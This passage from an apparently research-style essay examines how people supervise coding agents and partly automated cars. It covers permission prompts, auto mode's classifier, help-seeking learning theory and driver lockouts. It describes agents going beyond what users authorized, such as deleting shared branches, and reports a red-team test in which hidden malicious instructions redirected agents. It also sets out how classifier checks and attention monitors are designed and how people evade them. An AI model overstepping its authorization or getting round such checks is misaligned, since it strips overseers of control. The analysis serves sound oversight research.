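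AI companies want to remove the pause too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement for its automated check, points out that users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away" under the old default.

### How long agents wait

In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a week of records from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, covering 13.5 million sessions in June 2026. After the agent finished a piece of work, the median time before the user's next instruction was 25.2 minutes. They also report a median of only 2.9 minutes between the model's last call before such a break and its first call after it. The longer median seems to be taken over sessions and the shorter one over individual gaps, so sessions with many quick exchanges would weigh more in the shorter one.

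*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) recorded 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In about 4,300 sessions, the agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for the user, or 64.3% if each wait is capped at an hour. In a larger version of the data on the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the median wait was 86 seconds, but waits of over an hour made up about 90% of the waiting time. People usually reply quickly, and most of the idle time comes from sessions they left open during a meeting or overnight.

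Few of these waits are ignored requests for help. In most cases the agent had finished, and the user may have been reading the result, testing it or sleeping. Waits for permission seem to be much shorter. SyFI TraceLab compared the total time taken by each of 338,000 Codex tool calls (commands and other actions) with the time the action itself ran. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, had a median of 0.16 seconds and exceeded about ten seconds in only 1% of calls. But the data don't show which calls needed approval, and many probably needed none.

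Agents also stop to ask questions, and SyFI TraceLab found that users took seconds to minutes to answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action.

None of these measurements can show whether people answer more slowly because waiting is safe. That would require comparing these people with users whose agents do something harmful when nobody answers.

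### Users who turn off the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts instead of answering them faster. They can write an allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking, or bypass nearly all permission checks. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

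Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that runs a language interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive, because the agent can write and run a Python program that does almost anything. It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if they are of all users, and about half did if they are only of those with rules.

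In the earlier model, supervisors could choose only how ready to be for each request. Users of coding agents can also choose how many requests they receive. A request interrupts them if they answer it and delays the work if they don't. An allow-rule, which approves certain commands automatically, avoids both problems but lets through any bad command it covers.

This is different from risk compensation. A driver who ignores a takeover request relies on the safe stop, whereas a programmer who bypasses permission checks has removed the equivalent pause because it was a nuisance. The programmer might still be relying on a backup or a sandbox, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these sessions ran in an isolated environment, where mistakes may have done little damage.

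### When silence means yes

Another way to shorten the pause is to set a time limit. Claude Code sometimes asks the user to choose between options, such as two ways of building a feature. For a while, if the user didn't answer within 60 seconds, it picked one and carried on. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* complained that a minute was too short. Anthropic has since made waiting the default again, but users can still turn on a time limit. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, the agent takes whichever option is selected when the time runs out.

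Users of Cursor have reported unwanted time limits on the agent's questions. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes questions that expired after anything from 44 seconds to three hours. The agent received a message that the user had skipped the question, and continued without an answer. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user reported that a question could expire with a half-typed answer still in the box. These are individual bug reports, so they don't show how often this happens.

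| Situation | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompt | The agent waits |
| Claude Code question, default setting | The agent waits |
| Claude Code question with a time limit | The agent takes the selected option after 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes |
| Claude Code set to deny actions instead of prompting | Claude Code refuses the action at once, and the agent carries on |
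| Cursor question, in the reported faults | The agent carries on without an answer |

An agent may go ahead if the user doesn't answer a timed question, but not if the user doesn't answer a permission prompt. A user who has learned from permission prompts that ignoring the agent is harmless could wrongly assume the same of timed questions, which appear in the same window.

Products can also shorten the pause by reaching the user sooner. *Auto Mode* (ao92265) describes a feature that forwards Claude Code's permission prompts to a phone, where the user replies yes or no. The agent still stops safely until the user replies, but someone away from their desk is probably less able to study a command.

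### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for interactive use in the terminal and the VS Code editor on nearly all plans.

In a case Anthropic recorded, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic documents how auto mode handles such a command.

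Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It blocks commands the user has forbidden, asks before running those the user wants to approve personally, and runs those that a narrow rule allows. But it suspends very broad allow-rules, such as those for Python, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.

If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, apart from some protected files. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left these out so that the agent's arguments or hostile instructions in a web page could not lead the classifier to approve something. In the version Anthropic described in spring, a fast first stage flagged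 doubtful actions and a slower second stage reviewed them.

The classifier mainly judges whether the user authorized the specific action. A request to clean up old branches might cover only the copies on the user's own computer, so the classifier blocks the agent from deleting branches on the server. The agent receives the reason for the block, then either tries another approach, such as deleting only the local copies, or asks the user. The user can also approve the blocked action afterwards.

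After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. The pause may be short, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt, so a user who wants to get back to other work has a reason to click "yes".

An automated run may have nobody available to approve actions. Claude Code originally ended such a run after blocking too many actions, but now it refuses those actions and lets the agent keep working. This wastes less time but gives a misguided agent more chances to try something else. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the agent gets fewer answers to learn from.

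### What the check leaves for the user

If dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions the classifier blocks will be harmless, even if the classifier is accurate. A user might still assume that any blocked action must be dangerous.

Anthropic tested the spring version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

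Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocked actions would be false alarms. The two dangerous actions it missed would go ahead without a prompt, so even a user who answered every prompt correctly could not stop them that way. To catch them, the user would have to watch the agent's work, much as the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road.

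Most false alarms never reach the user, because the agent finds another way to do the task. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false blocks. However, false blocks can cluster. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If so, many of the prompts that auto mode brings back will be about harmless actions, and users could become habituated to approving them without thinking, even though the prompts are rare.

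Users can also choose which requests to keep. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) draws on an Anthropic employee's interviews with business customers. An engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he didn't want the agent to speak for him. He is probably more likely to read a prompt he asked for than one caused by a classifier error.

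### Automatic review in other products

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, this mode passes final approval of actions outside the agent's normal limits to a separate reviewing agent. Codex can also run with full access and no reviewer, which resembles bypassing Claude Code's permission checks. Cursor has an Auto-review mode as well.

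Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read and made 720 attempts against each model. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

Without a check, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test. The attacks came from outsiders, so the test didn't measure how well either check catches an agent's own mistakes.

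### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic had already found that the classifier caught far more planted commands than its hired testers did. In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real work by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated how serious the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

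Harm counted as serious from 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a database that a live product depends on. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 seriously harmful flagged sessions per million with manual approval and 72 per million with auto mode, which would reverse the result. The two rates would be equal if auto mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged each kind.

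Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks every action himself when an agent is working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if users review prompts well.

Sessions with manual approval may also include harmful actions that nobody saw beforehand because a broad allow-rule let the agent run them without a prompt. Auto mode suspends such rules, so some of its advantage could come from overriding users' settings rather than from judging commands better than people do.

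Other differences could have made auto mode look worse than it is. If people use it for longer tasks, each session contains more actions that could go wrong. Anthropic's figures don't adjust for task length. They also don't include the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

The comparison is therefore some evidence that auto mode did not cause an obvious rise in serious harm, but it can't show that the mode cut harm by more than half. A better test would assign the default mode at random and count harmful actions across all sessions. Users could still switch modes, but the two groups would start out with similar people and work.

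### Do users still watch?

Before auto mode existed, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one than new users did, but interrupted the agent more often. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does after one instruction. In a session with four turns, that difference would raise the chance of at least one interruption from 19% to 31%. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to stepping in when they see a problem.

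Users' stated reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Dangerous actions were not among the most common reasons. People who notice that an agent has misunderstood them are paying some attention, but they may still miss a command that sends a password to the wrong place.

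Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have been watching just as closely and found less to correct, but a low intervention count could also result from poor supervision of an unreliable agent.

In these sessions, no classifier checked the actions that people did not approve, so users had a good reason to watch the agent. Auto mode weakens that reason, and because users know about this protection, they could respond to it with risk compensation. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But that figure seems to reflect mainly the missing approval prompts, so it doesn't show whether people step in less often on their own initiative.

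The customers Vorwerck interviewed do seem to watch less continuously. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions at once and will "just check in when I need to". He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he approves each comment before it goes out. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't evidence of how people typically use agents.

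Broader data also show less involvement in long tasks. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzed records from Claude Code and classed human involvement as low if the user was active for no more than 30% of a turn. That was true of 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of ordinary ones. Part of the difference arises because involvement is measured as a share of the turn. Ten minutes of attention is half of a 20-minute turn but only a ninth of a 90-minute one. The data also can't distinguish a user who interrupts the agent from one who adds information.

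People still seem to concentrate on the decisions they care about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts gave the agent more freedom than novices did. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and they succeeded more often. Delegating the details is therefore not necessarily careless, although dangerous commands are usually among those details.

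People may move some of their monitoring to the finished code. Osmani describes a shift towards checking evidence the agent produces, such as test results and screenshots. But people don't always do this final review either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub, though the person who requested a change may have read it without leaving a formal review. Even a thorough final review can't stop an agent from deleting data while it works.

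### The rare request that remains

Suppose an agent has worked for three hours in auto mode, and the classifier blocks it for the third time in a row. A prompt appears while the user is supervising three other sessions. How well will the user answer the prompt?

Someone who sees only one prompt a day might look at it more carefully because they are less habituated to prompts. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than after 50 prompts. A prompt that rare also suggests that something needs attention.

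But the user may remember little about the task and need several minutes to work out what the agent is trying to do. The prompt could easily be another false alarm, and approving it ends the interruption. The user may also think that an action the classifier almost approved can't be very dangerous. That belief would be risk compensation, since it comes from trust in the classifier. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the excessive actions that reached them, though the groups were not fully comparable.

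Nobody has published a direct measurement. The simplest way to get one would be to repeat Anthropic's experiment with three groups. One would review every command, another would see only a few prompts without knowing why, and the last would see the same few prompts but know that a classifier had checked everything else. All three would then receive the same dangerous request. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of fewer prompts, and comparing the last two would show the effect of trusting the check. The sessions would have to last hours and give testers other work to do, because a tester who is waiting for the next prompt is much better prepared for it than one who has stopped expecting it.

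## Agents that learn by asking when people answer less often

An unanswered permission prompt holds up one task. If an agent learns from the answers it gets, silence also means it will have to ask about the same thing again.

Suppose a robot tidying a chemistry laboratory finds an unlabelled bottle. Pouring the contents down the drain could do irreversible damage, so the robot asks a technician what to do. If she tells it that such bottles go in the hazardous-waste cabinet, it puts them there from then on without asking. If she doesn't answer, the robot falls back on leaving the bottle on the bench, and asks again the next time it finds one.

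Theorists have studied agents that act alone where they are confident, defer to a person, called a mentor, where a mistake might be irreversible, and ask less as they learn. Without a mentor, such an agent may have no safe way to learn. For example, if one of two untried actions leads to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one, the agent can find out which is which only by risking the bad one.

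### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that keeps many possible models of the world and gives each a probability based on how well it has predicted so far. The agent selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen level β, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of those models predicts for it.

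To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behavior, according to their probabilities. If the mentor's expected value under these models exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for its own best plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever all of the agent's plans have a worst-case value of zero.

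Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can outperform a mentor who flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety result limits the chance that the agent ever causes an event that has never happened before, such as the robot poisoning the drain. That chance is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true model of the world and *c* depends on the event. If *cw* is 0.01, an agent with β = 0.9999 has at most a 1% chance of causing the event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. One of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the agent still considers that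 model, any plan that causes the event is worth nothing in the worst case.

The mentor in this model acts in the same time step as the request. Cohen and Hutter give no rule for a request that nobody answers. Their performance results also cover only the long run, so they don't show how long learning takes, even with a perfectly reliable mentor.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a limited number of questions

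In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure safety by the probability of getting through every step without irreparable harm. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding such harm minus the agent's. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, so if the robot treats one bottle the way the technician treated another, the added risk is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the bottles.

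Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about an ever smaller share of situations can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides situations into so many groups that the agent never asks about most of them, and an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess about the groups it never asks about, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

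The results are much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. (In technical terms, the class of possible policies needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated.) The agent then asks for help at random times to learn which policy the mentor follows. It also asks when a situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

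*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions are irreversible. Over *T* steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the agent could ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature and 530,000 with ten. The agent does become self-sufficient, but with ten features the guarantee may allow it to ask about half the time for a very long while.

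The mentor in both papers has a fixed policy and answers every question. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent gets the answer before it has to act. Neither model includes a technician who answers less often because the robot waits safely. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a mentor "may not always be available" and suggests studying agents that learn instead from bad but survivable experiences.

### A mentor who answers some of the time

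Suppose the technician answers each request with probability *a*, as in the earlier supervisor model, and the robot falls back to leaving the bottle alone when she doesn't. If her answers are independent, the robot has to ask 1/*a* times on average to learn one new thing, and all but the last of those requests end in a fallback.

| Probability of an answer | Requests per answer | Fallbacks per answer | Still no answer after ten requests |
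|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | Almost never |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 35% |

Real answers are unlikely to be independent. Ten requests during one lunch break may all fail for the same reason. Some questions may also be much less appealing than others. If the technician answers half of the questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, each answer takes about 5.6 requests on average, rather than the two suggested by her average probability of 0.5, because the less appealing questions take an average of ten requests each.

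Researchers who study how programs learn from human labels have long allowed for people who don't answer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) examines how the number of questions a program needs changes when a person sometimes declines to give a label. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) treats silence as informative, since an expert may decline a case because it is ambiguous. But when a technician ignores the robot because the bottle is safe on the bench, her silence reveals almost nothing about the bottle's contents, and a robot that took it as a sign of ambiguity would learn something false.

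### Safety holds up better than usefulness

Cohen and Hutter's safety bound should still hold when the mentor is unreliable, provided that the fallback never causes the event the bound covers. If the event is poisoning the drain, for example, the fallback could be to leave the bottle on the bench. The main step of their proof holds however the agent's actions are chosen, so the bound doesn't depend on how often the mentor answers.

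The agents in the two Plaut papers are more exposed, because they act alone in familiar situations using what they learned from earlier answers. In the 2025 paper, an agent that asks *m* random questions over *T* steps has an error bound roughly proportional to *T*/*m*. If only a share *a* of those questions get answers, the bound becomes *T*/(*am*), or nearly ten times as high at *a* = 0.1. The bound on the risk of catastrophe also rises, though the risk still goes to zero over a long enough run if *a* stays constant. The agent could compensate by asking ten times as many random questions, but a technician who already ignores nine requests out of ten would probably not welcome more.

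A fallback also has to be safer when the agent uses it more often. An automatic stop that seems safe enough in emergencies may be far too dangerous as the usual response to anything unfamiliar. Suppose a car learns by asking, and one automatic stop in 10,000 leads to a crash. While learning 1,000 new things, the car makes about 250 stops at *a* = 0.8, with an expected 0.025 crashes. At *a* = 0.1, it makes about 9,000 stops, with an expected 0.9 crashes.

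When people answer less often, an agent learns more slowly and is less useful, even if the fallback is perfect. If *a* is constant and above zero, Cohen and Hutter's agent should still match its mentor eventually, because their proof requires only some fixed chance that the mentor acts when the agent has reason to ask. But this may take much longer, and bottles pile up on the bench in the meantime.

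If *a* keeps falling, the agent may never catch up. Suppose the technician answers the first request about a new kind of bottle with probability 0.2, and each unanswered request halves the chance that she will answer the next. Even if the robot keeps asking forever, there is a 65% chance that she never answers.

### How the loop could develop

A better fallback could start a feedback loop. The technician's silence does less harm, so she answers fewer requests. The robot then learns more slowly and has to repeat its questions, which could make her even less attentive, because she gets used to them or has other work to do.

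The supervisor model can show how much repetition might matter. The probability of an answer was *L*/*k*, where *L* is the supervisor's loss from silence and *k* measures how tiring it is to stay attentive. Suppose the robot's questions would raise *k* by *r* if each needed only one request. Since each needs 1/*a* requests, they raise it by *r*/*a*, and the probability of an answer settles at

*a* = (*L* − *r*)/*k*

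With *k* = 10 and *r* = 1, a technician who loses 8 by staying silent answers 80% of requests without the effect of repetition and 70% with it. If a good fallback cuts her loss to 2, she answers 20% without that effect. With it, the share she answers falls from 20% to 13%, then 11%, and settles at 10%. The burden of repetition lowers that share by ten percentage points in both cases, but with the fallback it doubles the number of requests the robot needs per answer, from five to ten.

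If *r* is larger than *L*, she stops answering. A new robot with many questions might start at *r* = 3. Without a fallback, the technician would answer half its requests, the robot would learn, and *r* would fall. The fallback would make each unanswered request less harmful, but her loss of 2 would then be too small to keep her answering, so the robot would not learn and *r* would stay at 3.

These numbers are only illustrative, and repeating a request can also make people more likely to answer. Someone may ignore the first request but answer the third because it now seems important, or because answering is the only way to stop the robot from asking.

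### Models of people who respond to the agent

Most models of help-seeking agents still leave out part of this loop. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) allowed for requests that get no timely answer, and criticized an earlier system for not accounting for them. But *When To Seek Help* (2024), which models how a robot's behavior changes a person's trust, assumes the person always responds when the robot asks.

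*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several AI agents that send questions to the same person. She is available in each period with a fixed probability *a*, so an agent waits 1/*a* periods on average if no other question is ahead of it. The agents can also search old records for the answer. In the simulations, agents that always asked had average costs 6.3% above the best possible when the person was always available, and 60.1% above it when she was available a quarter of the time. Her availability doesn't depend on how often the agents ask or how safely they can wait, so the model can't explain why a person would become less available.

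Other recent models let people adjust their effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models workers who check an AI's suggestions and are paid according to the accuracy of the final result. When the AI is rarely wrong, checking rarely changes the result, so a worker gains little from it. In a simple version of the model, a worker's effort equals the AI's error rate times the payment for a correct result. Keeping effort at 0.5 requires a payment of 5 when the AI errs in 10% of tasks, and 50 when it errs in 1%. The required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, even with more complicated payments based only on accuracy.

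A worker who makes no effort submits the AI's own suggestion, so an AI that learns from the results gets its mistakes back marked as correct. In this respect it would be better off with no answer, which would teach it nothing false. Yin and colleagues propose planting some wrong suggestions and paying a bonus to workers who catch them, so that workers' effort depends on the planted errors instead of the natural ones.

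Two related models also predict that workers adjust their effort. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a more capable AI doesn't always improve the quality of work, because people may change how much they delegate and check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains why someone might accept AI advice even when their own judgment would be more accurate, if thinking takes enough effort. In both models, people respond to the AI's ability and the incentives, not to whether ignoring a request is safe.

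In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent learns when to ask and the human learns when to oversee. If the human does nothing, the agent's action goes ahead, which is the opposite of a safe fallback.

### Evidence for parts of the loop

The loop as a whole is a prediction. Testing it would require following the same people and agents long enough to see whether a safer fallback leads people to answer less often, and whether getting fewer answers leads the agents to ask more often.

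Some evidence suggests that people change how they teach as an agent learns. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that human trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, possibly because they saw the agent improving or because they were tired. To find out whether the agent's behavior mattered, the researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog whose behavior was secretly programmed in advance. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or well in the first two episodes. Workers judged the same later action more favorably if it was an improvement on what they had seen before. The experiment didn't test whether a safe fallback makes people teach less.

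Yu and colleagues followed reviewers of AI-written code and found that those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. An agent that relied on those comments would have less to learn from, though this would matter little if its code had improved.

### When the loop does not start

The loop is unlikely to start if the agent has few questions, because *r* in the model above is then small compared with *L* and repeated requests barely affect the supervisor. A robot that finds one unfamiliar bottle a month may wait a while for an answer but won't tire anyone. An agent can also reduce its requests by estimating how likely the person is to help. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot called MICoBot lowered its estimate to 0.25 after a simulated person refused a request, and took on most of the remaining steps itself.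 This prevents pestering, but a robot that underestimates people's willingness will attempt tasks it does badly. It could also stop asking the questions it would have learned most from.

People have more reason to answer if they can see the benefit. The technician might answer today if she knew that answering would spare her nine more requests about the same kind of bottle. In the model, such a benefit adds to *L*. With *L* = 2, *r* = 1 and an added benefit of 3, she would answer 40% of requests instead of 10%. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option offers this benefit, though the program then has to identify correctly which commands are similar. An explanation may help too. In MICoBot's user study, one person accepted the robot's next two requests after it explained that it couldn't use scissors.

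Finally, the agent may be able to learn without asking. Cohen and Hutter point out that having the mentor choose the actions for an initial period would strengthen their safety guarantee. According to the 2025 Plaut paper, an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the need for questions. The laboratory robot could study a year of disposal records before its first shift, which would take the technician's attention once instead of hundreds of times.

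Searching for an answer becomes more worthwhile as people become harder to reach. For an agent that has already asked and has no other work, Wang and colleagues find that another search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the expected cost of waiting for and getting a human answer, exceeds the cost of the search. In one of their examples, the agent gives up after five failed searches when the person is available half the time. By the same formula, it would give up after seven if the person were available a tenth of the time.

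They also tested AI agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the scripted human was available a quarter of the time and searches were low-cost, agents coordinated by their method had costs 27% lower on average than agents that always asked. All the agents chose the right supplier every time, so the difference came entirely from better decisions about when to search and when to ask. However, every successful search produced the correct date. A real agent that relies on old records may find an outdated date and then not ask the person who knows the current one.

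## Making fallbacks costly to keep supervisors attentive

A supervisor who loses little by ignoring a request has little reason to answer it. One remedy is to make ignoring requests worse for the supervisor. Designers usually do this by adding a penalty, such as switching off the automation for the rest of the trip, or by planting fake problems to catch people who aren't checking. They rarely make the automated stop itself more dangerous. Some economists have considered giving people a less reliable AI so that they have more reason to pay attention.

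In the supervisor model, any loss that follows a missed request adds to *L*, so supervisors respond more often. But every timely response counts as a good one in the model. A real monitor can usually detect only a hand, a glance or a click, and people may learn to provide these without paying attention.

### Warnings that end in a lockout

Most experience with such penalties comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road the whole time. The car checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and in some models whether the driver is looking at the road. If not, it warns the driver, repeats the warning more forcefully and eventually slows down. It may then prevent the driver from turning the automation back on, which engineers call a lockout.

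UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the timing for countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules. In the United States, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars on similar safeguards, and its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives the times a car must meet for the best scores. The table shows the latest permitted time for each stage, in seconds after the driver stops paying attention.

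| Stage | Regulation No. 171, eyes off the road | Regulation No. 171, hands off the wheel | Best IIHS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 | 5, or 10 if the eyes are on the road | 10, with two kinds of signal |
| Stronger warning | 8 | 15 or 20 | 20, with a third kind of signal or braking |
| Instruction to take control | 13 | None required | None required |
| Car starts its emergency slowdown | 18 | 25 or 30 | 35 |
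| Lockout | After the second automatic stop | After the second automatic stop | After the first slowdown |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in the 18 seconds between the driver looking away and the start of the stop.

Under both Regulation No. 171 and the IIHS version, the lockout lasts until the driver restarts the car. The IIHS version also requires the car to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and the lockout may begin only then. The later loss of convenience therefore doesn't reduce the driver's immediate protection.

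Lockouts have little effect on the ratings. A car that slows down and calls for help but never locks the driver out gets 5 penalty points, and cars with up to 9 can still earn the top overall rating.

Level 3 cars use a milder deterrent. According to UNECE, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to turn off films and other entertainment on its built-in displays when it requests a takeover. This removes one reason to ignore the request without punishing anyone who is unable to respond, but it doesn't affect a driver who is typing on a phone.

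### What a month of warnings taught drivers

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. If the car detected no force on the steering wheel, it flashed a blue light and displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds, it added a tone, and then two tones. If the driver still did nothing, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

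In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage, and 16 of those 72 ended in a lockout.

The rate of escalated warnings per mile fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth, though these warnings were so few that the true fall could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Lockouts fell from nine to one. Drivers had evidently learned to respond before the car penalized them.

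They had not become more attentive. First-stage warnings per mile rose by 26%. In the footage around these warnings, drivers spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). After a warning ended, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

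Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the warnings and used the gaps. Long lapses became rarer and short ones more common. Their estimates imply that the total time under warning rose slightly, from about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles to about 17. If the danger rises steeply with the length of a lapse, the drivers may still have been safer at the end of the month. The study didn't measure crash risk and examined behavior only around the warnings, not over whole trips.

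The effect of the lockout itself is uncertain. Four drivers experienced lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. That driver had fewer over time, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. But every car had the lockout, so there was no comparison group, and new owners might have learned to respond to the flashing light anyway. Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during a lockout, two of them within two seconds on one occasion. They may not have understood the penalty, which would have limited what they could learn from it.

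### Satisfying the monitor

Autopilot's sensor measured turning force, so it could not detect a hand resting on the wheel. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage warnings with usable footage. The footage showed the driver's hands in only nine of the lockouts, and in eight of these the driver was holding the wheel when the first warning began. Some of these drivers may have been looking at a phone, but others may have been penalized for holding the wheel too gently.

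The sensor could also miss inattention. Drivers ended two thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they did it with a knee or another body part. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

Camera checks are harder to pass, because the driver has to look up. But under Regulation No. 171, a glance at the road can count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, though manufacturers must have a way of dealing with drivers who keep looking away. UNECE acknowledges that current monitors cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. An eye camera would not have penalized the many drivers in the Gothenburg experiments who watched an obstacle approach and hit it because they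 expected the car to react.

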